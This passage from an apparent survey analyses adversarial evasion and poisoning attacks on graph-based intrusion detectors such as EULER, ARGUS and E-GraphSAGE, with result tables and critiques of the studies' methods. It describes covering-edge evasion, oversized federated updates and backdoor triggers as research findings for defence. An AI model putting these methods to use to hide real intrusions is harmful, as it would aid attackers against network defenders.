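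Xu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the covering accesses. The simpler one picks records that resemble both the target and the records the user has already opened. The other uses the detector's gradients to find accesses that make the target look more normal, and considers only accesses that the detector would not flag.

| Covering accesses | Simple method: target hidden | Simple method: whole attack succeeds | Gradient method: whole attack succeeds |
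|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 49% | 12% | 40% |
| 10 | 78% | 14% | 60% |
| 50 | 96% | 9% | 77% |

The simple method hid the target access more often, but its covering accesses usually exposed the attacker. With fifty covering accesses, the whole attack succeeded less often than the target access did without any disguise.

The larger attacks also add a lot of activity. The average user in these weekly graphs opened records from about 16 visits, so ten covering accesses would raise that number by nearly two thirds, and fifty would roughly quadruple it. A simple count of records opened might detect the increase.

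### What the attacker has to know

The gradient method requires the detector's parameters, and in the results above the attacker also had the complete graph of everyone's accesses. Xu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the detector but only part of the graph. When attackers knew about 10% of the edges, their success rate was 27% with two covering accesses and fell to 10% with fifty, so the attack was hardly ever better than doing nothing. When they knew 30% of the edges, success peaked at 36% with five covering accesses and fell to about 24% with fifty. Each extra access gives an attacker with incomplete information another chance to make a mistake.

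In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that even the weaker attacker is unrealistic. They estimate that a physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 accesses in a week, while 30% of the graph is nearly 25,000 accesses. They also question how a doctor or nurse would obtain a model that the hospital's IT staff run. An IT insider could obtain it, but could also bypass the detector entirely.

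Their criticism is sound, but they misread one result. Xu and colleagues found that about 95% of covering accesses went undetected when the attacker had partial knowledge. The critics report this figure as only 25%, which is close to the success rate of the whole attack.

An intruder who controls one machine cannot see every login on the network, but could design the covering connections against a different detector from the one in use. Xu and colleagues tested this on LANL, the Los Alamos logs, by using connections designed for EULER against the Katz index, a simple score based on the number of short paths between two machines. Fifty covering connections raised the share of hidden targets from 56% to 98%. The whole attack succeeded less often because the covering connections were often flagged. Its success rate also started at 56%, but fell to 38% with twenty connections and reached only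 68% with fifty.

### The attack on network logs

Wang and colleagues applied the gradient method to VGRNN, EULER and ARGUS after tuning them for each dataset. The attacker had white-box access and changed only the test data. The table gives the share of malicious events for which the whole attack succeeded. The column for zero added edges gives the share that the detectors missed without an attack.

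| Dataset | Detector | 0 edges | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANL | VGRNN | 0.12 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LANL | EULER | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LANL | ARGUS | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| OpTC | VGRNN | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| OpTC | EULER | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpTC | ARGUS | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
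| Company traffic | VGRNN | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Company traffic | EULER | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Company traffic | ARGUS | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Wang and colleagues write that the three detectors perform similarly on LANL and that two added edges are enough to hide every attack event. Their figures support this for EULER and ARGUS, but VGRNN still caught about a third of the events with two added edges, and hiding all of them took five.

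The EULER result is also stronger than that of Xu and colleagues. Their attack on EULER, using the same LANL dataset, succeeded 48.5% of the time with two edges and 99.8% with five. They ran EULER on 30-minute snapshots, whereas Wang and colleagues used three-hour snapshots and list no recurrent network among their settings for LANL. If Wang and colleagues used none, their EULER ignored earlier snapshots when it scored logins. That may have made it easier to fool, but neither study tested this.

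These rates apply to single events, but an intruder usually has to hide several. As Larroche notes, all the labelled attacks in LANL belong to one simulated intrusion and nearly all start from the same machine, so an analyst who sees some of them could uncover the rest. If each event independently had a 68% chance of staying hidden, ten events would all stay hidden only about 2% of the time. Events from one machine are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be much higher. A success rate of 100% avoids this problem, but the added edges are also counted per event, so a long intrusion could need many more edges.

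Timing may also limit the attacker. EULER and ARGUS used six-minute snapshots on OpTC, the simulated company network, and both merge repeated connections between the same two machines into one edge. If the covering edges have to fall in the same snapshot as the target, an attacker who needs ten edges from one machine must contact ten different machines within six minutes. Other defences could detect such a burst.

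### Why did the attack fail on the company's traffic?

For the third dataset, Wang and colleagues sampled one day's traffic from a large company, covering about as many machines as LANL. In a separate virtual network, they simulated attacks modelled on three hacking groups, then merged the recordings into the company's traffic.

They suggest that the covering attack failed because the detectors flagged connections too readily. The covering edges that would have hidden an attack best were themselves flagged, and those that were not flagged did little to hide it. In the earlier example, if the threshold were 0.9 instead of 0.5, A's connection to C would raise an alert at 0.88. Making that connection would bring the connection to S up to only 0.73, so the detector would still flag it.

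Taken to the extreme, a detector that flags every connection is impossible to evade but useless. The detectors were not that bad, but their false positive rates on the company's traffic were very high:

| Simulated attack | VGRNN | EULER | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OilRig | 6.5% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Sandworm | 24.3% | 26.4% | 22.7% |
| Wizard Spider | 6.9% | 10.6% | 7.2% |

Without traffic statistics, ARGUS had detection rates between 85% and 100%, but its precision was only about 1% to 5%. Even at 5%, an analyst would have to check 20 flagged edges on average to find one real attack. Adding traffic statistics raised ARGUS's false positive rate for Sandworm to 38%.

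The apparent robustness is therefore of little use to a defender, because an intruder whose connection is flagged along with a quarter of the normal traffic is fairly well hidden. To get a manageable number of alerts, the company would have to lower the likelihood threshold. More attacks would then pass without disguise. More covering edges would pass too, so the covering attack might start to work.

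Wang and colleagues' explanation fits what they observed about the covering edges, but they did not test it by changing the threshold and repeating the attack. The way they built the dataset might also have contributed. Each simulated attack involved only four or five hosts, recorded outside the company's network. Those hosts may have had so little normal history in that network that few of their possible connections looked likely enough to serve as cover. The explanation also leaves unclear why ARGUS became easier to fool with twenty or more added edges while VGRNN and EULER did not.

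A detector with low precision can still be easy to evade. EULER's developers reported an average precision of only about 5% on LANL, yet the covering attack hid every event in that dataset. In Wang and colleagues' account, evasion depends on how likely a connection has to be before the detector lets it pass. Because real attacks are so rare, a detector can have low precision even when it doesn't set this threshold high.

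### How well do these detectors work without an attack?

Larroche retested EULER and ARGUS in 2026 and found that earlier studies had made detection look much easier than it is. On LANL, both detectors' developers had kept only logins that used NTLM, an authentication protocol that the simulated intruders used. A real defender would not know which protocol an intruder will choose. Larroche kept all remote logins, which left 702 malicious events among about 370 million, and scored individual events instead of merged edges.

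| Dataset | Detector | Average precision reported by the developers | Average precision in Larroche's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANL | EULER | 5.23% | 0.02% |
| LANL | ARGUS | 32.27% | 0.09% |
| OpTC, all malicious activity | EULER | 8.8% | 0.51% |
| OpTC, all malicious activity | ARGUS | 80.74% | 3.36% |

An average precision of 0.02% means roughly 5,000 alerts for each real attack. King and Huang stress that a lateral movement detector needs an extremely low false alert rate.

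Another problem with OpTC is that it has no labels for individual events, and researchers have often counted all traffic from a compromised machine as malicious, including ordinary traffic. The version that ARGUS's developers used has 21,731 connections labelled malicious. Larroche checked the logs against the simulated intruders' own report and found 1,359 malicious connections, of which only 249 were related to lateral movement. When Larroche counted only lateral movement as malicious, EULER had an AUC of 53% and ARGUS 43%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

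Wang and colleagues used the OpTC data as ARGUS's developers had prepared it. If Larroche's labels are right, most of the "attacks" that the covering edges hid on OpTC may have been ordinary traffic from compromised machines. The results still show that added edges can change the detectors' decisions, but they are weak evidence that the edges can hide lateral movement. The LANL labels are more reliable because they came with the dataset.

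Larroche did not test covering attacks, but these results suggest that a defender who wanted a workable number of alerts on a network like LANL would miss many intrusions even if nobody disguised them. The detectors caught 82% to 88% of events before the covering attack, but that was on the easier version of the dataset.

### The detectors left out

Wang and colleagues did not attack the other two detectors in their study, PIKACHU and Anomal-E. Both have two separate stages. PIKACHU, for example, learns machines' vectors from random walks through the graph and then trains a separate model to find anomalies. The gradient method needs to calculate how a new edge would change an anomaly score, which it cannot do for either detector.

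PIKACHU and Anomal-E may still be vulnerable to covering attacks. An attacker could try edges designed to fool another detector, as Xu and colleagues did with the Katz index, or use a method that needs no gradients. In other experiments, changes to traffic statistics disrupted Anomal-E.

PIKACHU had the lowest false positive rate on the company's traffic in all three scenarios, at 0.2% for OilRig, but the comparison was biased in its favour. It set its threshold using the true labels of the test data, which no real defender has, and Wang and colleagues had to remove some of the normal traffic because PIKACHU ran out of memory. In Larroche's test on LANL, PIKACHU's average precision rounded to 0.00%.

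## What is known about attacks on the training data?

A poisoning attack changes what the detector learns, so it could in principle hide many later intrusions, whereas a covering attack leaves the trained detector unchanged and disguises one intrusion at a time. Only two published studies appear to have tested deliberate poisoning of graph neural network detectors, and both attacked models that learn normal behaviour. No published study appears to have tested false labels, altered training features or hidden triggers on supervised detectors such as E-GraphSAGE.

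Other studies also use the word "poisoning", but "feature poisoning" sometimes means evasion. The phrase does refer to training data in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, where Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025) corrupt the data of one participant in ten, but that paper is about federated learning rather than graph neural networks.

### Adding connections before training

Xu, Hao and colleagues, who introduced the covering attack on hospital records, also tried adding the covering accesses to the training data. In their example, a children's nurse wants to open an elderly woman's record. The attacker first adds accesses by other children's nurses to elderly women's records. A detector trained on those logs should learn that such accesses are normal and later fail to flag the nurse's access.

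The attack mostly failed, even though the attacker knew the model and its training algorithm. It succeeded only with powers that Xu, Hao and colleagues call unrealistic, such as making over 10,000 accesses in a week or giving the added accesses extra weight in training. An average week in their data has about 82,500 accesses, so 10,000 more would increase the total by 12%. One account could not produce that many, because the average week covers only 2,916 patient visits and the graph counts repeated accesses to the same visit once. By comparison, ten covering accesses were usually enough at test time.

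Xu, Hao and colleagues think poisoning failed because hospital data change quickly. Many patients in the test period did not appear in the training data, so the detector had learned nothing about them that an attacker could have corrupted. In the LANL dataset, the same servers appear in both periods. Poisoning EULER worked slightly better there, though evasion was still easier.

They think this confirms their explanation, but the two experiments also used different detectors and different kinds of activity. If the explanation is right, the hospital result offers little reassurance to a company, because a company's servers usually stay in place for years.

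### A malicious participant in joint training

Federated learning lets several organisations train a shared detector without exchanging their logs. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated weights to a server, which averages them. A malicious participant can corrupt both its logs and the update it sends.

In *Entente*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a training-time attack against EULER. They found only one earlier study of such attacks on graph-based detectors, the one on hospital records. Their attacker inserts into its own training logs the connections it plans to use later, and enlarges its model update to outweigh the others.

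Suppose three honest participants each want to raise a weight by 1 and a malicious one wants to lower it by 1. The average change is +0.5. If the malicious participant multiplies its update by 25, the average becomes (3 − 25)/4 = −5.5. Xu, Li and colleagues defend against this with norm bounding, which shrinks any update Δ that is longer than a limit M:

bounded Δ = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

With M = 1, the malicious update shrinks back to −1 and the average returns to +0.5.

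The table shows the share of malicious edges that evaded detection. One participant was malicious in each experiment.

| Dataset | Participants | Norm bounding | Added edges per malicious edge | Malicious edges missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANL | 4 | Yes | 22 to 80 | 9.3% in all five runs |
| LANL | 4 | No | 22 to 80 | 11.4% and 40.6%; training failed in the third run |
| OpTC | 3 | Yes | 148 to 1,513 | 13.4% to 17.7% |
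| OpTC | 3 | No | 148 to 1,513 | 28.2%; training failed in the other two runs |

Xu, Li and colleagues do not report what share of the training data the attacker corrupted. On LANL, the added edges total roughly 11,000 to 40,000.

They also do not report how many malicious edges EULER missed without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the damage poisoning caused. With norm bounding, the attack may have had almost no effect. The miss rate on LANL stayed at 9.3% while the number of added edges nearly quadrupled, and on OpTC the largest attack hid fewer edges than the smallest. The attack does appear to have hurt detection when norm bounding was not used, since EULER's average precision on LANL fell from 0.82% to 0.18% in the run with the 40.6% miss rate.

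In the runs where training failed, the attacker succeeded in sabotaging the model but not in hiding an intrusion. The oversized updates made the model's weights unusable, which every participant would notice.

This attacker is also much more powerful than an intruder on one infected computer, because it can edit logs after they are collected and controls an organisation's whole contribution to training. On the other hand, Xu, Li and colleagues tested only one attack, which relies on the oversized updates that norm bounding is meant to stop, so the results provide little evidence about subtler poisoning. The team also tried adding random noise to the updates, which can deter poisoning, but struggled to do this without making the detector much less accurate.

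Two other federated systems also use graphs, but their results don't show how poisoning affects a detector that classifies parts of a traffic graph. *Adaptive graph attention-based federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* uses a graph of the participating devices to set the level of trust in each one, but its detector combines convolutional and recurrent networks. *GRAF-IDS* (2025) uses a graph to group the participants' updates. Under label-flipping attacks, its accuracy was up to 5% higher than that of plain averaging.

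### Attacks already present in "normal" traffic

A detector that learns normal behaviour depends on clean training traffic, although it has no labels to corrupt. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024) lists misconfiguration, attacks under way during collection, and deliberate manipulation among the reasons the traffic may not be clean. Xu, Li and colleagues note that even LANL's supposedly attack-free training period may contain malicious events.

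Two studies measured the effect of leaving some attacks in the training data. Caville and colleagues compared clean and mixed training of Anomal-E with four outlier-detection algorithms. The table gives the macro F1, the average of the F1 for attack records and the F1 for benign ones:

| Algorithm | UNSW-NB15, clean | UNSW-NB15, 4% attacks | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, clean | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 4% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
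| PCA | 83.6% | 92.2% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| Isolation forest | 85.6% | 92.4% | 95.4% | 81.1% |
| CBLOF | 84.2% | 91.7% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| HBOS | 88.5% | 91.9% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

Isolation forest had the biggest loss on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, even though its detection rate rose from 85% to 92%. The published accuracy implies that the loss came from its false positive rate, which rose from about 0.1% to about 10%. Part of the change may come from tuning, because each algorithm has a setting for the expected share of outliers.

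Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros (2025), in *AutoGraphAD*, tested training-data contamination of 0%, 3.36% and 5.76% on UNSW-NB15. Their detector learns to reconstruct the traffic graph and flags flow records it reconstructs badly. Its macro F1 fell only from 84.2% to 83.4%. They also retested Anomal-E, whose macro F1 with PCA rose from 82.4% to 84.2%.

The other published measures imply that, despite that rise, the detection rate of Anomal-E with PCA fell from nearly 100% to about 88%, while false alarms became rarer. This would be expected if the detector had learned to treat some attacks as normal traffic. But the detection rate rose with CBLOF, so the pattern is not consistent.

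Both detectors may also be less robust in practice than they appear in this study. Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros used labels to choose the settings at each contamination level, which an operator without labels could not do. They also picked a different version of AutoGraphAD for the highest level.

In both contamination studies, the researchers left a sample of the datasets' existing attacks in the training data, and neither study involved an attacker. An intruder could concentrate on making one particular connection look normal, and this could succeed even if the average score changed little.

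### False labels and hidden triggers

Malicious traffic in the training data is useful to a supervised detector if it is labeled correctly, but false labels are a danger. An attacker might not need access to the labels to make them false, since an intrusion that analysts miss may enter the training data as benign traffic. Larroche's recount of the malicious connections in OpTC suggests that labels can also be badly wrong even when no attacker causes the errors.

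*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) warns that message passing can spread the errors from a small number of corrupted labels across a graph, and describes defences as underexplored. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit each label, using an embedding that contains information about the neighbours. A false label therefore affects how the model treats other records in similar surroundings, even though the labels themselves do not travel along the edges.

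Another weakness of E-GraphSAGE is that it gives all flow records between the same two endpoints identical embeddings. If one record is labeled "attack" and another "benign", the model cannot classify both correctly, whatever its weights. It is unknown how much this matters in practice.

The closest figures for traffic data come from a detector built from decision trees. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) flipped 60% of the labels held by one of three participants in federated training. That participant's accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the shared detector's accuracy stayed stable. The shared detector pools everyone's trees, so the honest participants' trees remain intact. Averaging neural network weights mixes honest and corrupted contributions, so the result may be less stable.

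Backdoors, or hidden triggers, are harder to notice. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a chosen pattern, then gives the output the attacker wants. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) showed that this can work on traffic classifiers with only a small share of poisoned data and without changing any labels, so checking the labels would not expose the attack. The paper also stresses that flow records are difficult to poison because their fields constrain one another.

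Most research on backdoor attacks against graph neural networks uses data other than network traffic. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first such attack, in which inserting a small subgraph makes the model assign a chosen label to an entire graph. The attack had little effect on accuracy for clean graphs. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024), a survey, lists later attacks on the classification of nodes and edges, which is closer to what intrusion detectors do, but it classes them as attacks on general graph neural networks. On a real network, the attacker would have to produce the triggering pattern with traffic, and other machines' connections could disturb it.

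### Would results from other graphs carry over?

Poisoning can be very effective on citation graphs, in which nodes are papers and edges are references. *Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* (2018) reduced a model's accuracy on a targeted group of nodes to as little as 1% by retraining it on data that included fake nodes. Zügner and Günnemann's better-known 2019 attack uses meta-gradients, which estimate how a change to the training graph would affect the trained model. *An edge sensitivity based gradient attack on graph isomorphic networks* (Srinivasan and OmKumar, 2025) describes this attack as foundational.

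These results would apply to traffic graphs only if three conditions held. First, the corrupted training data would have to remain relevant at test time. Citation experiments often train and test on a single fixed graph, but a traffic detector keeps receiving new graphs with new endpoints. Second, the attacker would have to make the changes using only connections from machines they control, whereas research on citation graphs often allows changes anywhere. Third, the corrupted share of the data would have to be large enough to affect the detector. A standard citation benchmark may have only a few hundred labelled training nodes, so a handful of false labels has much more effect there than among hundreds of thousands of flow records.

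The attacker's traffic also has to end up in the training data. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) argues that evasion is easier than poisoning because it requires no access to training. This is less true of intrusion detection, where anyone who can send traffic while the defender is collecting training data can influence that data. Regular retraining may weaken evasion attacks, but it gives an intruder more opportunities to influence the training data.

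Mathematical guarantees against poisoning are only beginning to appear. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) presents the first effective guarantees against both false labels and altered edges. They apply to node classification, so they suit LineGraphSAGE better than E-GraphSAGE or EULER.

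## Do the results hold across datasets and on a physical testbed?

Moving a detector to a different dataset can lower its score as much as an attack does. Zhan and colleagues ran three detectors, E-GraphSAGE, Anomal-E and CAGN-GAT Fusion, on three public datasets in a common format and on a merged version. They also attacked all three detectors and tried two of them on traffic from a small physical network. Unlike most of the earlier studies, they published precision and accuracy as well as the detection rate, so their results also reflect false alarms, which the detection rate doesn't measure. However, some of their figures contradict each other.

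### The same detectors on different data

CAGN-GAT Fusion is a graph neural network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour instead of taking a plain average. Zhan and colleagues gave all three detectors the same kind of flow graph, with one node per IP address. E-GraphSAGE therefore worked with whole machines here, not with pairs of address and port. The table shows accuracy without any attack:

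| Detector | BoT-IoT | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | UNSW-NB15 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomal-E | 48.8% | 94.5% | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| E-GraphSAGE | 98.3% | 64.0% | 97.4% | 67.5% |
| CAGN-GAT Fusion | 94.0% | 92.9% | 69.6% | 85.1% |

Each detector did badly on one dataset, a different one in each case. Anomal-E's failure on BoT-IoT is the easiest to explain, because Anomal-E looks for outliers and Wang and colleagues rejected BoT-IoT as unsuitable for detectors that learn normal behaviour. Zhan and colleagues suggested reasons for the other two failures, such as E-GraphSAGE's averaging being sensitive to how features are distributed, but did not test them.

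On UNSW-NB15, CAGN-GAT Fusion had an F1 of only 0.18 and a precision of 0.10. If both figures describe the attack class, it detected about 84% of attacks, and its F1 was low because about 90% of its alerts were false alarms.

The type of graph may also have contributed. Jahin, Soudeep and colleagues (2025) designed the model in *CAGN-GAT Fusion* for samples of 5,000 records, which they linked by similar features, whether or not the records shared an address. Zhan and colleagues changed both the data and what a link represented, so the drop from the original F1 of 0.92 cannot be attributed to the data alone. In a graph built from similarity, altering a record's statistics can also change which records it is linked to, so a feature attack can also be a structural attack.

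The merged dataset is meant to test "distribution drift", the change in traffic after a detector is trained. It is a mild test if the training and test records come from the same mixture. Zhan and colleagues also describe training on some sources and testing on others, which would be a harder test, but their results table lists only the individual and merged datasets.

Two of the merged results must contain an error. With two classes and an accuracy of a, F1 cannot exceed 2a/(1 + a). E-GraphSAGE's accuracy of 67.5% allows an F1 of at most 0.81, but the published F1 is 0.884. Anomal-E's published F1 of 0.977 is also slightly above its limit of 0.972. This matters because Zhan and colleagues cite Anomal-E's score as evidence that it generalises well.

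### What each metric reveals under attack

Zhan and colleagues tried three attacks. The white-box attack was projected gradient descent, with changes to the features limited to ε. The two black-box attacks removed edges or injected nodes. The table shows the strongest version of each, except that Anomal-E's gradient results were the same at ε = 0.1 and 0.2:

| Detector | Condition | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate |
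|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomal-E | Clean | 81% | 91% | 10% |
| | Gradient attack, ε = 0.1 | 21% | 21% | 100% |
| | 30% of edges removed | 81% | 92% | 11% |
| | 20% nodes injected | 76% | 40% | 10% |
| E-GraphSAGE | Clean | 90% | 94% | 83% |
| | Gradient attack, ε = 0.7 | 73% | 65% | 91% |
| | 30% of edges removed | 90% | 94% | 83% |
| | 20% nodes injected | 73% | 80% | 84% |
| CAGN-GAT Fusion | Clean | 86% | 95% | 74% |
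| | Gradient attack, ε = 0.7 | 69% | 74% | 54% |
| | 20% of edges removed | 86% | 95% | 74% |
| | 20% nodes injected | 79% | 79% | 71% |

The clean scores differ from those in the merged-data table, although both sets of detectors were supposedly trained on the merged data. E-GraphSAGE's accuracy is 90% here and 67.5% in the merged-data table, so an attack's effect is best measured against the clean row in the same table. The detectors also seem to have been tested on different mixes of traffic. Judging by the clean scores, about 21% of Anomal-E's test records were malicious, compared with about 45% for the other two.

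Anomal-E barely worked even before the adversarial attack. It missed 90% of the malicious records, and its accuracy of 81% was only slightly better than the 79% it would have got by flagging nothing. Under the gradient attack it flagged nearly every record, so its accuracy fell to 21%, the share of records that were malicious. Its detection rate rose from 10% to 100%, so measuring only that rate would have made the attack look like an improvement.

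The gradient attack also made E-GraphSAGE flag more traffic, both malicious and benign. Only CAGN-GAT Fusion's detection rate fell sharply, from 74% to 54%. These results do not show which detector resists the attack best, because Zhan and colleagues tested Anomal-E with limits up to 0.2 and the other two with limits up to 0.7.

With 20% node injection, E-GraphSAGE's precision fell from 94% to 80% while its detection rate stayed about the same. The injection increased false alarms, probably by more than the drop in precision suggests. The published figures are consistent only if the malicious share of the records rose from about 45% to about 73%. In that case, the false positive rate rose from about 4% to more than 50%, and the larger share of malicious records kept precision from falling further.

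The steady detection rate may also be misleading, because the attack might have hidden some of the original malicious traffic. If the clean graph has 45 malicious and 55 benign records, the attack must add about 104 malicious records to reduce the benign share to 27%. An 84% detection rate then means that the detector catches about 125 of the 149 malicious records. Those could include all 104 added records and only 21 of the original 45.

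The malicious share of the other two detectors' records hardly changed, so this complication does not affect them. CAGN-GAT Fusion's false positive rate rose from about 3% to 15%, and Anomal-E's rose from about 0.3% to between 4% and 5%. Their ability to detect attacks fell little or not at all, so their results are clearer evidence that node injection mainly caused false alarms.

### Why removing edges did so little

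Averaging probably explains why the detectors tolerated the loss of up to 30% of the edges. Suppose a node has 40 malicious records with a value of 0.9 on some feature and 60 benign ones with a value of 0.1, for an average of 0.42. Removing 30 records at random takes away both kinds in proportion, leaving about 28 malicious and 42 benign ones, so the average stays at about 0.42. An attacker adding records can choose to add only benign ones, and adding 30 of them lowers the average to 0.35.

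Removing an edge also removes its record from the evaluation, so the detection rate covers only the malicious records that remain.

This result doesn't show that the detectors could withstand an attacker who chose which edges to remove, and nodes with only one or two records would be less stable. But few attackers could delete records, so this gap matters less than the others.

### Why other node injection tests found missed attacks

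Venturi and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they added nodes, and E-GraphSAGE missed nearly all attacks in their largest test. Part of the difference is that they reported only missed attacks under adversarial conditions and did not measure false alarms.

The studies also directed the added traffic differently. Venturi and colleagues had compromised machines send benign flows to new endpoints, which makes the surroundings of malicious records look more normal. In Zhan and colleagues' related test of a language-model filter, the injected nodes represent attack infrastructure that sends traffic to existing machines, which makes the surroundings of ordinary records look more suspicious. If their main experiment used the same kind of injection, false alarms would be expected.

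Zhan and colleagues' larger nodes, whole computers instead of single ports, probably also diluted the effect of added flows.

### The physical testbed

Zhan and colleagues built their test network from five Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. One was the attacker, and the other four simulated smart-home devices by sending messages modelled on an Amazon Echo Dot's traffic. The attacks were a port scan and several floods of traffic, some with forged source addresses. The dataset has 4,161 flow records from about an hour of traffic.

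| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-GraphSAGE | 93.7% | 86.9% | 96.3% |
| CAGN-GAT Fusion | 88.3% | 76.1% | 96.4% |

Neither detector had been trained on traffic from this network, so the high detection rates are encouraging. The results exclude Anomal-E because the open-source exporter could not produce all the features Anomal-E requires.

However, the testbed evaluation did not measure adversarial robustness in the sense used for the other attacks. It used ordinary, undisguised floods and scans, and did not compare clean and altered versions of the same attack. Zhan and colleagues connect floods with forged addresses to node injection because these floods add many new nodes to the graph. But in the testbed, those nodes were part of the attack itself rather than camouflage for something else.

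Floods and scans are also easy to notice, so the results provide little evidence about a quiet botnet or an intruder using stolen credentials. The published scores do not separate the scan from the floods.

The false alarms would be a problem even on this tiny network. The published figures imply that about 35% of the records were malicious and that E-GraphSAGE wrongly flagged 7.7% of the benign ones. If the scores cover all 4,161 records, E-GraphSAGE raised about 210 false alarms in an hour and CAGN-GAT Fusion about 440. With ten benign records for every malicious one, the same error rates would give a precision of about 56% for E-GraphSAGE and 38% for CAGN-GAT Fusion.

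### Detection in real time

A detector on a live network has to decide before it has seen as much traffic as most published tests provide. Venturi, Pellegrini and colleagues measured what this costs E-GraphSAGE, with no adversary interfering. They trained it on complete graphs, then tested it on 100 windows of each length, starting at random times. The table shows the average F1 for seven of their twelve detectors:

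| Attack | Complete graph | 1 second | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0.985 | 0.671 | 0.781 | 0.808 | 0.920 | 0.979 |
| Murlo | 0.997 | 0.851 | 0.706 | 0.835 | 0.959 | 0.969 |
| DDoS | 0.942 | 0.683 | 0.795 | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.955 |
| Injection | 0.958 | 0.500 | 0.643 | 0.902 | 0.947 | 0.952 |
| Virut | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.952 |
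| Rbot | 0.954 | 0.885 | 0.935 | 0.904 | 0.721 | 0.954 |
| Scanning | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.926 | 0.869 |

The Neris detector needed an hour of traffic to reach an F1 above 0.9, which gives an intruder plenty of time to act. The DDoS detector reached that level within ten minutes, and the Virut detector's F1 hardly changed. Venturi, Pellegrini and colleagues argue that for attacks like this, a conventional model that uses only traffic statistics may do as well and use fewer resources.

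More context sometimes made the results worse. The scanning detector's precision fell from 94% on the complete graph to 78% in three-hour windows, while its detection rate rose slightly. The Rbot detector did badly in one-hour windows but recovered in three-hour windows.

These scores may still be too favourable, because Venturi, Pellegrini and colleagues kept only windows with at least one malicious and one benign record. A live detector would mostly process windows with no attack, where any alert would be false. However, the detectors were trained on complete graphs, and training them on short windows might recover some of the loss.

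Detectors that learn normal behaviour are similarly sensitive to snapshot length. On OpTC, Wang and colleagues found that longer snapshots sharply lowered the average precision of EULER and ARGUS. A longer snapshot merges more events into each edge, so is more likely to combine an attack with normal activity. Very short snapshots, however, give the detector too little context.

### How test design affects a success rate

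Researchers often increase the share of attacks in their test data, which raises precision. Pujol-Perich and colleagues discarded 90% of the graphs that contained only benign traffic. About 12% of the records in CIC-IDS2017 are malicious, but the share in the data they kept was probably about 30%. Venturi, Pellegrini and colleagues used 20 benign records for each malicious one, and the group's later studies used ten.

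A graph neural network's detection rate can depend directly on how many benign records are in the test set, because those records may be neighbours of the malicious ones. For most other models, it would not. Removing benign traffic can make an attack's neighbourhood look more malicious, and it leaves fewer records to dilute whatever the attacker adds.

A random split of the records can make the test too easy, and it also breaks up the graph. If a node has ten records and a random fifth go into the test set, the test graph has about two of them. One added record then makes up a third of the node's average instead of an eleventh, so structural attacks could look stronger than they would on full traffic.

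Splitting by time avoids this and doesn't necessarily lower the score. Venturi, Pellegrini and colleagues trained and tested on different days for most attacks, and E-GraphSAGE still averaged an F1 of 0.972 on CTU-13 and 0.956 on ToN-IoT with complete graphs. The large losses in their study came from the short windows.

Tuning can also leak information from the test set. Wang and colleagues tuned their detectors for the best results on the test data, which a real defender could not do, so their clean detection rates are close to the best case.

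A detector that already misses most attacks can look robust because it has few detections left to lose. In Zhan and colleagues' test, Anomal-E detected 10% of attacks both before and after node injection, so it would look perfectly robust if judged only by the change in its detection rate. Counting every missed record as a successful evasion would be just as misleading, because the attack would get a 90% success rate from records the detector already missed. A detector that flags too much can also look robust, as happened with the covering attack on company traffic.

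Wang and colleagues sensibly left CIC-IDS2017 out of their attack experiments because VGRNN, EULER and ARGUS had detection rates on it about 70% lower than those of PIKACHU and Anomal-E. The same three detectors had caught most of the malicious logins in LANL, so good detection on one dataset may not carry over to another.

### The main attack studies compared

The last column of this table should not be read as a ranking, because the metrics measure different kinds of harm:

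| Study | Attacker's knowledge | Change | Data | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pujol-Perich and colleagues | None needed | Packet size or timing | CIC-IDS2017 | Weighted F1 | 0.99 before and after |
| Zhou and colleagues | Surrogate model | Selected features at selected nodes | UNSW-SOSR2019 | Precision | 0.85 to 0.5 |
| Yan and colleagues | White-box | Optimised features | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Accuracy | E-GCN: 99% to 54%, with many false alarms |
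| Venturi and colleagues | Type of model, some endpoints | Random added flows and nodes | CTU-13, ToN-IoT | Detection rate | E-GraphSAGE: most botnet traffic missed with one benign flow per node |
| Galli and colleagues, random flows | Type of model | Random benign flows | CTU-13 (Menti) | Detection rate | E-GraphSAGE: 100% to an average of 2.7% |
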